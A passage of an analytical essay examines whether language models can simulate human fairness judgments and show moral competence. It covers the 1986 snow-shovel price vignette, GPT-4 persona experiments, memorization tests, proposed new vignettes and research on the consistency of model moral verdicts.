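An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect the answers. Suppose a model rates the price unfair 90% of the time when it assumes the store's costs are unchanged, and 20% of the time when it assumes they have risen. If it assumes a cost increase in 5% of cases at $20, it rates that price unfair in 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 87% of cases. If it assumes one in 30% of cases at $100, the figure is 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 20% = 69%. The model would seem to find the $100 price fairer, although it applied the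 same standard to both.

An effect like this might help explain why the price mattered so little to GPT-4. GPT-4 could also treat a $100 price as a sign that the store is unusually greedy, which would push the answers the other way. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a researcher could do so with Gui and Toubia's method, by asking the model to complete the sentence "The store paid $__ for each shovel" at each of the four prices.

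An obvious remedy is to add a sentence saying that the store's costs have not changed. This suits a study of the model's own judgment, because cost is a relevant fact. It is riskier when simulating people, because the 1986 respondents heard no such sentence and a model may give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coke only if it cost no more than the rival, whereas real shoppers are less attentive and vary more. Adding personal traits had a similar drawback. As the researchers increased the number of traits from 14 to 30, the model's predictions at first got closer to people's choices and then got worse.

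Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment. For the shovels, the prompt would explain that a survey gives each respondent one of four prices at random and that the respondent doesn't know about the other three. It would then ask the model to predict the answer of someone who sees $100. In their study, such prompts reduced the average error of every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

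The remaining errors can be large. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between the predicted and actual share of buyers fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is far too wide for most purposes. Further training on some of the human answers reduced it to 13 points for products outside the training set, and to 11 when the prompts also described the experiment, but this requires a human survey. A change in the model's role may also explain part of the improvement from the new prompts. The original prompt gave the model the role of a customer, while the new one described the experiment and gave the model the role of an expert in predicting customers' behavior. A researcher who wants the model's own judgment of the store cannot use the new prompts, because they produce predictions about other people.

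Horton and his co-authors reply that people fill in gaps too. In their hiring experiment, a minimum wage raised the hired worker's hourly pay by about $1.31 when the prompt didn't mention a typical wage, and by $1.98 when it gave $12 as the typical wage. They think human managers, given no typical wage, would probably also guess one from what the applicants asked for. They consider the comparison between random groups still valid and see the difficulty as applying the result to other settings.

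The reply is convincing for facts about the store but weaker for facts about the respondent. The Canadians who answered the shovel question also had to imagine the store's costs, and they might have imagined different ones if the new price had been $100. But a person's income and memories of snowstorms don't depend on whether she hears "$20" or "$100". When a prompt describes a simulated respondent only as "conservative", the model has to supply the income and memories, and it may supply different ones for each price.

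## Whether models apply a rule or recall a famous study

A language model could call the $20 shovel unfair without comparing prices and costs, because the question and its result have been in print for forty years, often together. A teaching handout, McGraw Hill's *Ethical dilemmas*, has students judge several of the 1986 vignettes and then compare their answers with a table, which lists 18% "acceptable" and 82% "unfair" for the shovels. Only a model's developers could say whether its training text included this handout, but a model trained on pages like it would have been given the question and the answer together.

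Memorization means that a model gives an answer because the study or its result was in the training text, rather than because it applied a rule to the case. A researcher who suspects memorization needs to specify what the model memorized, because memorizing different things would lead to different answers.

### Wording, result and general opinion

A model may have memorized only the wording of the vignette. Given "A hardware store has been selling snow shovels for", it would continue with "$15", then the snowstorm and the increase to $20. The memorized wording doesn't include a verdict on whether the increase is fair, but the model's answers might become less stable when someone paraphrases the vignette.

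A model may also have memorized that most people called the price rise unfair. It would then answer "unfair" to the shovel question and close copies of it. It would also accept the grocer's higher price for lettuce, because that result is in the same 1986 paper. But the model could not use memorized results to judge a situation unlike any of the published vignettes.

A memorized general opinion would apply to the most cases. Many texts unrelated to the 1986 survey condemn shops that raise prices in an emergency. A model that learned from them that price gouging is unfair would call a price increase unfair even for a new product in a new emergency, in any language. It might also have learned that libertarians tend to defend such increases and socialists tend to attack them, which would make its answers differ between personas.

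A model that follows dual entitlement would differ from all of these by accepting a price rise that only covers a higher cost.

| What produces the answer | The 1986 shovel question | New product, new emergency | The same, but the seller's costs rise by as much as the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized wording | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Memorized result | Unfair | No prediction | No prediction |
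| Memorized opinion about gouging | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Dual entitlement | Unfair | Unfair | Acceptable |

Horton and his co-authors use two economics students to illustrate the difference between memorizing an answer and memorizing a rule. One has learned the solution to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, and writes it down whenever the problem comes up. The other has learned the definition of an equilibrium and can find one in a game she has never seen, so only she can still find the answer when the payoffs change. The authors think language models' predictions are often more like the second student's. In questions about fair prices, changing the seller's costs is equivalent to changing the payoffs.

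### The recall test of 2023

When Horton began his experiments, he expected models to repeat their training text. He changed his mind partly because of a test on the money-splitting games, which come from a 2002 paper by the economists Charness and Rabin. He asked text-davinci-003 what share of people had chosen "Left" in four of the games. Its answers were 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, and the true figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%. The answers were off by an average of about 36 percentage points, compared with 25 for answering 50% every time, so the test gave no sign that the model had memorized the results.

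Horton argued that GPT-3 was like a student who has crammed for an exam. It could recite the value of π, for example, but couldn't use it in simple practical settings. He saw this as an advantage, because a model that applied the theories it had read could distort a simulation.

Even for GPT-3, the test is weak evidence about whether the model had learned the shovel result. Horton asked for four separate figures and identified the games by labels from the original paper, such as "Berk29", which few other texts would repeat. The shovel result is a single number that teachers have repeated for decades. A model that fails to recite a figure could also still have learned which answer most people gave.

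The test is even weaker evidence about later models. Horton warned in 2023 that more capable models would make the problem worse and advised researchers to avoid textbook framings, though the shovel prompt followed the 1986 text almost word for word. By 2026, he and his co-authors considered it almost certain that the Charness and Rabin study was in the training data of every model they used for the games.

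The 2026 paper therefore relies on other arguments. One is that models invent facts, which they could not do if they only repeated their training text. This shows that models do more than repeat, but a model that invents some facts can still recall others. Another argument is that models without personas still chose differently from people in those games. This is better evidence because it concerns what the models did, not what they could recite. It does not apply to the shovel experiment, which had no condition without a persona.

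A stricter approach is to require that the experiment be new to the model. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, set this condition for what they call a Turing Experiment, in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants. Neither the procedure nor the model's training data should include earlier data from that experiment, because the model might repeat those data. They admit that this is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model on an enormous amount of text, so they wrote new material for three of the four classic studies they simulated. For Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give another person electric shocks, they devised a different scenario with the same structure.

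The shovel question at $20 fails this standard because its wording and result are both public. The prices of $16, $40 and $100 meet it better because the 1986 survey did not include them.

New questions don't always prevent recall, however. Aher and colleagues also wrote their own general-knowledge questions to see whether simulated people would make the varied errors that real people make. With some of the newer models, including GPT-4, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to obscure questions, such as the melting point of aluminium (660°C). The models could recall these facts even though the questions were new. Similarly, a model given a new vignette could recall opinions people have already expressed about the same issue.

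### Ten languages and twenty new vignettes

Horton and his co-authors (2026) worried that GPT-4 had memorized both the 1986 study and other texts that connect political labels with economic views, so they ran three further experiments.

For the first, they translated the prompt into French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Greek, Japanese, Mandarin, Korean and Arabic. For the second, they asked GPT-4 to write ten vignettes that changed the product, place or event, or all three. In one, a bakery raises the price of artisan bread from $15 to $20 on the morning before a major holiday. In others, a bookshop charges more for novels after an author announces a signing, and a convenience store charges more for sunscreen just before a heatwave.

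For the third, they asked GPT-4 for ten "adversarial" vignettes, written so that "the same combination of variables will get people to answer differently". These were meant to produce a different pattern of answers if the usual one depended on the shovel story.

Each experiment kept the six personas and four prices, and GPT-4 judged each of the ten versions ten times in every combination at temperature 1. That makes 2,400 answers per experiment, of which the analysis of the translated prompts uses 2,397. The authors then fitted the regression they had used for the original vignette to each set:

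rating = constant + (effect per dollar × price rise in dollars) + difference for the persona

The moderate persona is the reference, so its rating in the translated experiment is the constant, 2.35. The difference for the socialist persona is −0.60, which gives a rating of 2.35 − 0.60 = 1.75, a quarter of the way from "Unfair" (2) to "Very Unfair" (1).

These figures are the formula's values for a price rise of zero dollars, not average ratings as the paper describes them. The four price rises in the experiment average $29, and each dollar lowers the translated ratings by about 0.004, so the average ratings are about 0.12 lower, at roughly 2.24 for moderates and 1.64 for socialists. The difference between the two personas stays the same.

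| | Original | Translated | Rewritten | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (moderate persona) | 2.86 | 2.35 | 2.73 | 2.58 |
| Socialist | −1.44 | −0.60 | −1.01 | −1.17 |
| Leftist | −1.38 | −0.54 | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| Liberal | −0.73 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Conservative | +0.31 | +0.01 | +0.42 | +0.52 |
| Libertarian | +0.86 | +0.85 | +1.22 | +1.21 |
| Variation explained by price and persona | 85% | 46% | 83% | 82% |

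In the rewritten and adversarial vignettes, the left-leaning personas were again stricter than the moderate one, and the right-leaning personas were more tolerant. This order hardly changed when GPT-4 wrote vignettes meant to alter the answers.

Translation had a larger effect, which extended beyond the liberal persona. The conservative persona became almost indistinguishable from the moderate one, and the gap between socialists and moderates shrank by more than half. Judging by the regression's standard errors, price and persona also left about twice as much variation unexplained as in the original experiment. Differences between the languages are the most likely source, but the published results pool all ten, so readers can't tell whether, for example, the Greek answers differed from the Korean ones.

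The paper is also inconsistent about the procedure. It first describes GPT-4 answering in each language, but a later passage on robustness says the authors translated the prompts into other languages and then back into English. The second procedure would be a much weaker test, since it would amount to testing ten English paraphrases. The liberal persona's changed position fits the first procedure better, because English paraphrases would probably keep the English meaning of "liberal".

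### What survives these tests

The rewritten vignettes are good evidence that the models did not rely on memorized wording, because a model that depended on the exact 1986 text should have answered differently about bread and sunscreen. They are also fairly good evidence that the answers did not come only from a memorized result, because the 1986 survey contains nothing about holiday bread.

The vignettes are not conclusive evidence because they keep the structure of the original, in which a shop sells something for $15, an event increases demand, and the shop raises the price. A model could recognize the shovel question even with a different product. Teachers also make such substitutions. McGraw Hill's handout replaces the Cabbage Patch doll of 1986 with a Beanie Baby, a toy from the following decade, and keeps the original result.

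A model may still recall the study when the questions are translated. Translation removes the English wording, but economists teach the study in other languages too, and a model that has learned a fact in one language can often use it in another.

The results of all three experiments are consistent with models having memorized an opinion about price gouging. A model that had learned only that gouging is unfair, and that people on the left mind it more, would give much the same answers about shovels, bread and sunscreen, in any language where the political labels keep their meaning. Memorization would therefore produce the stability that Horton and his co-authors found.

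Another experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence against memorization. It is modeled on a 2024 study by the economist Ryan Oprea, who asked people how much they would pay for the contents of 100 boxes, some of which held $25. In one version they would receive the contents of a single random box, and in the other the average of all the boxes, which involves no risk. People misjudged the value in the same way in both. Language models did too, and whenever a model misjudged the risky version it also misjudged the riskless one. Horton and his co-authors think the models are unlikely to be recalling Oprea's study, because it became widely known only in 2024 and the riskless version was new.

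They also consider whether the models were relying on decades of published research about lotteries, much as a model might repeat a memorized opinion about gouging. They reply that the more capable models misjudged the boxes most when the persona was "very bad at math", and that a search of the literature found no established link between being bad at math and this error that a model could have learned. This reply doesn't work for the shovels, because many texts connect socialism and libertarianism with opposite views of markets, and a model could easily have learned that connection.

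### Costs are missing from the variants

In the three rewritten vignettes that the paper describes, the price goes up when demand rises or is about to rise. None of them includes an increase in the seller's costs, so, like the shovel question, they cannot distinguish dual entitlement from a dislike of all price rises. The other rewritten vignettes and all the adversarial ones are in a computer notebook accompanying the paper.

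Even if one of the adversarial vignettes does mention a cost increase, the published analysis would hide its effect. The regression has terms for the price and the persona but none for the vignette, so it averages the answers to all ten. If GPT-4 rated a single vignette that mentioned a higher cost one point fairer than the others, the overall average would rise by only 0.1. Horton and his co-authors could settle this by reporting the answers they already have separately for each vignette.

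Having GPT-4 write the vignettes was also risky, because a model that associates unfair prices with emergencies is likely to write more emergencies, even when told to write something that would change people's minds. A researcher who already knows which fact should matter can write the vignettes herself and change only that fact.

### A test that could separate the explanations

The 1986 survey includes vignettes about higher costs, such as the lettuce and the peanut butter, but their results are also public. The handout lists the peanut butter and shovel results in the same table. A model could answer all of these correctly from memory, so the test needs new situations.

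One vignette could involve a camping shop that has been selling water filters for $24. In the emergency version, a burst pipe leaves the town without clean tap water. The vignette then states what the shop paid for the filters it is selling and its new price, for example, "The shop paid $6 more than usual for each filter in its latest delivery. It raises the price to $30."

The table shows the answers that each of four explanations predicts for six versions. The last column is for a shortcut that a model might have learned from textbooks, which is that a price rise is fine if the seller's costs have gone up at all.

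| Version | Dual entitlement | Dislikes every price rise | Condemns price rises in emergencies | Accepts any price rise if costs rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, cost unchanged, price up $6 | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Emergency, cost up $6, price up $6 | Acceptable | Unfair | Unfair | Acceptable |
| Emergency, cost up $2, price up $6 | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Acceptable |
| Ordinary week, cost up $6, price up $6 | Acceptable | Unfair | Acceptable | Acceptable |
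| Ordinary week, cost unchanged, price up $6 | Unfair | Unfair | Acceptable | Unfair |
| Emergency, cost unchanged, price unchanged | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The first version has the same structure as the shovel question, and all four explanations predict the same answer to it. Their predictions differ for the other price increases. A model that follows dual entitlement has to compare the price increase with the cost increase, accepting a $6 price increase when the cost has risen by $6 and rejecting it when the cost has risen by $2. The last version identifies a model that answers "unfair" to everything.

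A researcher can test whether a model is recalling a famous result by keeping the original wording and changing the fact that should decide the answer. The prompt would repeat the shovel question and add that the store had paid $5 more for each shovel. Under dual entitlement, the answer should now be "acceptable". If a model judges the price increase acceptable for water filters when their cost rises by $6 but still unfair for shovels when theirs rises by $5, it is probably recalling the published answer. Asking about the 1986 result directly, in a separate chat, would show whether the model can also recite the 82% figure. This version of Horton's recall test would be more informative because it would concern the right study and the researcher could compare what the model recites with its judgments.

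Testing one product is not enough, because a model that chose between "unfair" and "acceptable" at random would match the dual entitlement column once in 64 attempts on average (2⁶ = 64), and any single story may contain a detail that affects the answer. Ten products in six versions each would give 60 vignettes, which is still a small number for a model that answers in seconds. Researchers should present each vignette twice without a persona, reversing the order of the two answers the second time.

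People should judge the vignettes too, with each person seeing only one version of a story. Most may accept the $6 price increase when costs rise by $2, even though it is unfair under dual entitlement.

A model that matched the first column for all ten products would have done more than recall an answer. It might still have learned the rule from the 1986 paper, which states it explicitly, just as the better economics student learned the definition of an equilibrium from a book. Once the vignettes and their results are published, they could enter the training text of later models, so anyone repeating the test would have to write new vignettes.

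## Whether agreement with people shows moral competence

A language model that calls the $20 shovel unfair gives the same answer as 82% of the Canadians in the 1986 survey. Some readers will take this as a sign that the model understands fairness. That inference needs three premises:

1. The model's fairness judgments agree with people's.
2. People's fairness judgments are broadly right.
3. A system that is reliably right is responding to what makes the answers right.

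If all three hold, the model has moral competence, meaning that it gives acceptable answers because of the considerations that make them right.

There is little evidence for the first premise. GPT-4 agreed with the Canadian majority when given left-leaning personas but mostly did not when given right-leaning ones, and no published experiment shows how a model answers the shovel question without a persona. Even if a newer model agreed with people about shovels, lettuce, rents and wages, the conclusion would still depend on the other two premises.

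### Are people right about price gouging?

Price gouging usually means raising prices sharply in an emergency. Most American states have laws against it, and most people think it is immoral. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2008) argues that they are largely mistaken. He counts a price rise as gouging only if the goods are necessary and the rise goes well beyond the increase in the seller's costs. By this definition, the grocer in the 1986 lettuce example is not gouging, because he raised his price by exactly the 30 cents that his costs rose. The hardware store is a borderline case, because people can disagree about whether a snowstorm is an emergency and whether $5 is a sharp rise.

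Zwolinski argues partly from the effects of high prices, which give people elsewhere a reason to bring in more supplies and give buyers a reason to take only what they need, leaving more for others. Each buyer also gains from the purchase, or she would keep her money. Another of his arguments, non-worseness, appears in the title of his later paper, *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice* (2009). If a seller does nothing wrong by staying at home and selling nothing, it is hard to see how he does wrong by offering a sale that the buyer prefers to no sale.

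Dual entitlement gives a different answer because it uses a different comparison. In the non-worseness argument, the alternative to a $20 shovel is no shovel, so the customer is better off. The 1986 respondents seem to have compared the $20 shovel with a $15 one, which leaves her $5 worse off. Neither comparison is obviously correct. The store is open and has shovels in stock, so it could sell her one for $15. But a store that expected to have to charge $15 after every storm might stock fewer shovels.

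Jeremy Snyder replied to Zwolinski in *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* (2009). According to Giberson's *Price Gouging*, Snyder accepts that markets generally allocate goods efficiently, even after a disaster. He thinks price gouging is wrong because it denies poorer people fair access to things they need. Suppose one shovel is left. A wealthy man who already owns a snow blower would pay $30 for it as a spare, and a cleaner who has to dig out her car to get to work can pay at most $18. If the shovel is priced at $20, he gets it, but at $15 she could buy it if she arrives first. Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so the highest bidder may not be the person who needs the shovel most.

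Zwolinski's answer was that any objection about justice has to name a better arrangement that is actually available, and that the ones Snyder proposes do worse on justice than market prices. The usual alternatives do have drawbacks. A queue favors people with free time, and a lottery ignores need altogether. (The public is less troubled by this, judging by its preference for a queue when football tickets are scarce.)

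The dispute over the shovels depends on facts that the vignette leaves out. The argument about supplies is much weaker if no more shovels can arrive for a week, and so is the argument about access if nearly everyone in town can afford another $5. A person could reasonably answer either "acceptable" or "unfair".

The 1986 results also give a reason to doubt that majorities are always right. Most people condemned the car dealer's surcharge and most accepted the end of his discount, although buyers paid the same extra amount in both cases. Unless buyers could learn something relevant about the normal price from the discount, one of the two majorities was wrong. A defender of the second premise can answer that "broadly right" allows for some errors, but the evidence about models rests on the shovel question, where the right answer is disputed.

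### What economists think of gouging laws

The Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of prominent economists. In May 2012, according to Econlib, it asked them about a Connecticut bill to ban "unconscionably excessive" prices during severe weather emergencies. The blog The Dangerous Economist (2024) reports that 51% disagreed or strongly disagreed that the state should pass the bill, and 8% supported it.

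The opponents gave different reasons in the comments that the Kent A. Clark Center published with this poll. David Autor thought that letting prices allocate scarce goods, such as umbrellas on a rainy day, was generally efficient. Several others objected mainly to the drafting, complaining that nobody could tell what "unconscionably" meant. Angus Deaton considered distribution more important than efficiency in such short-lived conditions. Richard Thaler, one of the three researchers behind the 1986 survey, called the law unnecessary because big firms hold their prices anyway. He thought the law would be bad if it also covered the people with trucks who help to meet demand.

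The panel's opinions changed with the product. In a poll during the Covid-19 pandemic, also published by the Kent A. Clark Center, 51% of the panel agreed that using prices to clear the market for surgical masks was bad for the public, and 14% disagreed. Asked whether laws against high prices for essential goods in a crisis would raise social welfare, 23% thought they would, 25% thought they would not, and 33% were uncertain. Richard Schmalensee said masks might be special because a mask is worth more to society on a first responder than on a "rich recluse", whereas for most goods, "like snowshovels", such effects on other people are unimportant. Markus Brunnermeier wrote that the answer depends on supply, because when supply cannot respond, high prices only bring sellers extra income.

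Econlib cautions that most of the panel are experts in other fields. A larger problem with using these polls against the Canadians is that the poll questions were about laws and welfare, not fairness. Zwolinski distinguishes three beliefs, all of which he rejects: that laws against gouging are justified, that gouging is wrong even where it is legal, and that it reflects badly on the seller's character. An economist could reject the first and accept the other two, because a shop can treat its customers unfairly even if there is no good reason to pass a law against it.

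The public does not seem to give much weight to economists' arguments against anti-price-gouging policies. Klofstad and Uscinski (2023), in *Expert opinions and negative externalities do not decrease support for anti-price gouging*, expected support for these policies to fall when people learned about their possible harmful effects, but found no drop. People may have ignored good evidence. They may also have been judging fairness, in which case evidence about efficiency gave them little reason to change their minds.

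### A model that sides with the minority

Consider a model that finds Zwolinski's side of the dispute more convincing and carries the same attitude over to ordinary price rises. It calls the shovels, the peanut butter already in stock, the lettuce and the higher rent all acceptable. Measured against the shares of people who objected in 1986, its typical miss is

√((0.82² + 0.79² + 0.21² + 0.25²) / 4) ≈ 0.59,

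or 59 percentage points. By this measure, a model with a considered position on prices does twice as badly as a coin toss, which would miss by 29. If that position happens to be correct, though, it has answered all four questions correctly.

The same thing can happen to a model that is stricter than the public. In 1986, a narrow majority accepted a table factory keeping its price when its costs fell. A model that followed the argument that firms should share their savings would rate this as unfair.

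Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, find that existing tests of moral reasoning in language models focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Such tests will mark down any model that disagrees with people for a good reason. This is less of a risk on questions where both sides of the dispute agree, such as whether a seller may raise a price just enough to cover a higher cost. Zwolinski's definition does not count such a rise as gouging, dual entitlement permits it, and most respondents accepted it in the lettuce and rent vignettes. If a model condemns the lettuce grocer, few people on either side will defend its answer.

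### Moral performance and moral competence

A model that gives morally acceptable answers has good moral performance, however it produces them. The third premise is that reliable performance is a sign of competence.

The terms come from linguistics. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge in particular situations. A tired speaker may make grammatical mistakes that she would recognize the next morning, so her performance falls short of her competence. Performance can also exceed competence, as when a tourist uses a phrase book to read aloud perfect sentences in a language he doesn't know.

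Two store managers who keep shovels at $15 after a storm could differ in the same way. One thinks charging more would take advantage of her customers. The other follows a head office manual that forbids price changes in bad weather. They behave identically until the supplier raises the price of the next delivery. The first manager sees that a higher price is now justified, while the second keeps following the manual.

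Competence in this sense concerns judgment, whatever the motive. Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Kant argues that the act has no moral worth. The shopkeeper may still know which price is fair. Freire and colleagues distinguish competence from "moral agency", the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility, and from "moral status", which concerns whether something can itself be harmed. A model could judge prices competently without having either.

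A person's performance is usually good evidence of their competence. If a new colleague gave sensible verdicts on fifty unfamiliar pricing problems, few people would suspect that she had memorized the answers, but with a language model, memorization is a serious possibility.

An answer supports competence over imitation only if a competent judge is more likely to give it than an imitator is. Suppose an imitator of common opinion answers "unfair" to the shovel question 95% of the time, and a competent judge, who may side with the minority, does so 80% of the time. A competent judge is then 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84 times as likely as an imitator to answer "unfair", so someone who thought competence and imitation equally likely should lower the probability of competence from 50% to about 46% after that answer. Now suppose the price of water filters rises in an emergency by exactly as much as their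 cost. A competent judge accepts this 90% of the time, and a model that has learned only the general condemnation of gouging accepts it 20% of the time. The competent judge is 4.5 times as likely to answer "acceptable", so that answer raises the probability of competence from 46% to about 79%. The shovel question gets most of the attention, but a model's answer to it may provide almost no evidence of competence.

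There is also a gap between the first two premises and the third. If the first two are true, the model was right on the questions it has been asked. The third requires it to be reliably right, including on questions nobody has asked yet. Joshua May and his co-authors on a 2026 paper in *Nature* reason in the opposite direction, from competence to reliability. They wrote that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale" (quoted in UAB Reporter, 2026). If that is correct, a researcher cannot assume reliability in order to prove competence.

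### Imitation, many considerations and pluralism

Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities wrote the *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026). May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter that people who speak of "moral expertise" in models are assuming a capacity that nobody has tests for. The evidence they rely on is mostly about performance. In recent studies, many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, including the writer of the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist.

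Haas and colleagues discuss three obstacles to a proper test, including what they call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model reasoned about a case or reproduced patterns from its training text. Because models have probably absorbed the tests written for humans, they call for new questions that would expose a model that guesses the expected answer. One example involves an artificial insemination that would make a father his own half-brother. Few texts discuss such a family, so a model has little to copy, though it might confuse the case with incest.

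They also want researchers to repeat each question in different formats. In one case they cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether the prompt was multiple choice or asked for a short open reply. The shovel experiments had the models pick from the four fixed answers of the 1986 survey, so they don't show whether GPT-4 would have condemned the store in an open reply.

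A second obstacle is that moral judgments depend on many considerations at once. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party. A competent judge has to take the party into account and ignore irrelevant details, such as whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The roadmap proposes including both relevant and irrelevant details in every question and varying them.

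People's judgments about a price increase depend on details such as the seller's costs, the buyer's need and the use of the extra money, but not on the color of the shovel being sold. Some details also change how much others matter. Most respondents in a 1986 study objected to auctioning the last doll, but not when the proceeds went to UNICEF. A model that had learned "auctions in a shortage are unfair" as a fixed rule would misjudge the UNICEF case, so researchers need to change two or more details together as well as one at a time.

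Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, break moral competence into five parts: noticing the morally relevant features, weighting them, seeing what reasons those features give, combining them into a judgment, and recognizing when information is missing. They criticize tests that use prepackaged scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. The shovel question is an extreme example, since it has only two short sentences and almost no irrelevant words. It also doesn't test whether someone recognizes missing information. A careful judge might want to know whether the store's costs had gone up, but none of the four permitted answers lets her ask.

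The remaining obstacle is pluralism. UAB Reporter's account of the roadmap emphasizes that values vary between cultures and describes a proposed worldwide effort to write culturally specific tests. Views on fair pricing vary too. In the pandemic survey by Snir and colleagues, Israelis objected to unexplained price rises far more often than Americans did, so one answer key would not suit both countries.

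Freire and colleagues emphasize that a single model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own. They consider this the most troublesome of the three obstacles and cite a description of language models as "a superposition of perspectives". The persona results fit this description. A model that condemns the price rise as a socialist and approves it as a libertarian reproduces what socialists and libertarians tend to think, without making a judgment of its own.

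The persona results also don't show that a model lacks such a judgment, because the coach may well have an opinion. Removing the persona may not settle the question, since the model's answer may then come from the role of helpful assistant, which developers train it to play. A judgment, unlike another role, would hold up when the prompt pushes the other way. In Huang and Zhang's experiment with contradicting users, Claude Opus 5's verdicts held up and GPT-5 mini's did not. But a model can also resist pressure because it is rigid, so resistance is evidence of a judgment only if the model does change its verdict when the facts change.

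### People also learn fairness from others

One reply to the worry about imitation is that people also learn what is fair from others, so if learning this way ruled out moral competence, nobody would have it. Children learn about fair pricing from what parents and friends tell them and from hearing adults complain about shops, not by reasoning from first principles. Kahneman and colleagues noted that even adults can come to accept a practice they once resented after it has spread.

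This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses model judgments simply because they come from text. It does not solve the facsimile problem, which concerns what the learner can do now, not how it learned to do it. A child who learns by copying is still only imitating if all she can do is say "that's not fair" when prices go up. A few years later, she may accept that the baker has to charge more because flour costs more, and be able to explain why the toy shop has no such excuse.

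Freire and colleagues see a deeper difference between people and language models. Accounts of human moral judgment usually include emotion, bodily experience and a life among other people, and people's decisions affect their own lives. A child who overcharges her friends for lemonade loses customers and perhaps friends, whereas a bad verdict has no such consequences for a language model.

These differences matter a great deal for moral agency, but their importance for judging prices is less clear. Courts remove judges who have a personal stake in a case, so lacking a stake can't by itself disqualify a judge. Experience may still be necessary for learning which considerations matter and how much. For example, someone who has never been short of money may underestimate how much an extra $5 matters. If experience is necessary, models that lack it should make mistakes on new cases, and researchers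 can look for those.

### Is consistency enough?

One might also reply that verdicts on a few famous questions prove little, but that verdicts on many more cases could show competence. If a model judged thousands of new cases well, ignored irrelevant details and changed its answer whenever a relevant fact changed, one might say that competence consists only of this, since nobody checks for anything more in a human colleague.

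If ten features of a pricing decision can each be present or absent, they produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different cases, and twenty features produce more than a million. A model that correctly judged a random sample of those million cases would almost certainly be using something more general than a list of memorized verdicts.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* similarly argues from everyday use that models have a remarkable ability at "normative reasoning of a certain kind", because they successfully decide which requests to answer and which to deflect for millions of users. But everyday requests are a poor sample for judging moral competence, since most of them probably resemble earlier requests and nobody checks most of the answers.

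In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested consistency directly, without deciding which answers are right. They placed nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three invented jobs. In each job, the model had to take or decline one action, and either choice was defensible. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings at five levels of seriousness and ran each combination 100 times. They also wrote versions in which everyone concerned wanted the same outcome.

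Each model received four scores. The table adapts them to prices and shows how a model that always answers "unfair" would do.

| Property | What it would mean for prices | Always "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Rewording the vignette doesn't change the answer | 1 |
| Monotonicity | As the price rises, answers move in one direction only | 1 |
| Decisiveness | Repeated runs give the same answer | 1 |
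| Pareto viability | When everyone affected wants the same outcome, the answer follows their wishes | 0 |

The last score is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of unanimous cases that the model gets right. Always answering "unfair" is right when everyone opposes the price rise and wrong when everyone wants it, for instance when the customers of a cooperative have voted for it. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of case, *c* is one half and the score is zero. The overall score is then also zero, because it is the fourth root of the product of all four scores. The test therefore detects a model that calls every price rise unfair, which the 82% figure cannot do.

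No model did well throughout. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and a high score in one job did not predict a high score in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on a chemical leak and 0.21 on a customer's question about data privacy. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the change was as large as 99 points.

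In one job, the model had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined it as too expensive. As the extra cost rose from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending the upgrade in 96% of runs to 2%. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed their recommendations. GPT-5.4 recommended it steadily less often up to the fourth cost level, then more often at the fifth, where the harm was greatest.

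These results count against the idea that current models already have the required consistency, though three dilemmas are a small sample. The researchers chose hard cases, where wording is most likely to change the decision. They also did not test people, so nobody knows how much a human employee's decisions would vary across the five wordings. Libert and colleagues leave open how to interpret the variation in the models' decisions. A model's behavior alone is consistent with either a coherent policy that the wording disturbs, much as tiredness can cause mistakes in a speaker who knows the grammar, or no underlying policy at all.

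*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which evaluates how well eight models pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Irrelevant changes to the text altered how many features the models listed but had less effect on the moral content of the lists. The two studies are compatible because listing what matters is easier than deciding. A model may reliably mention the customer's budget yet give it a different weight each time.

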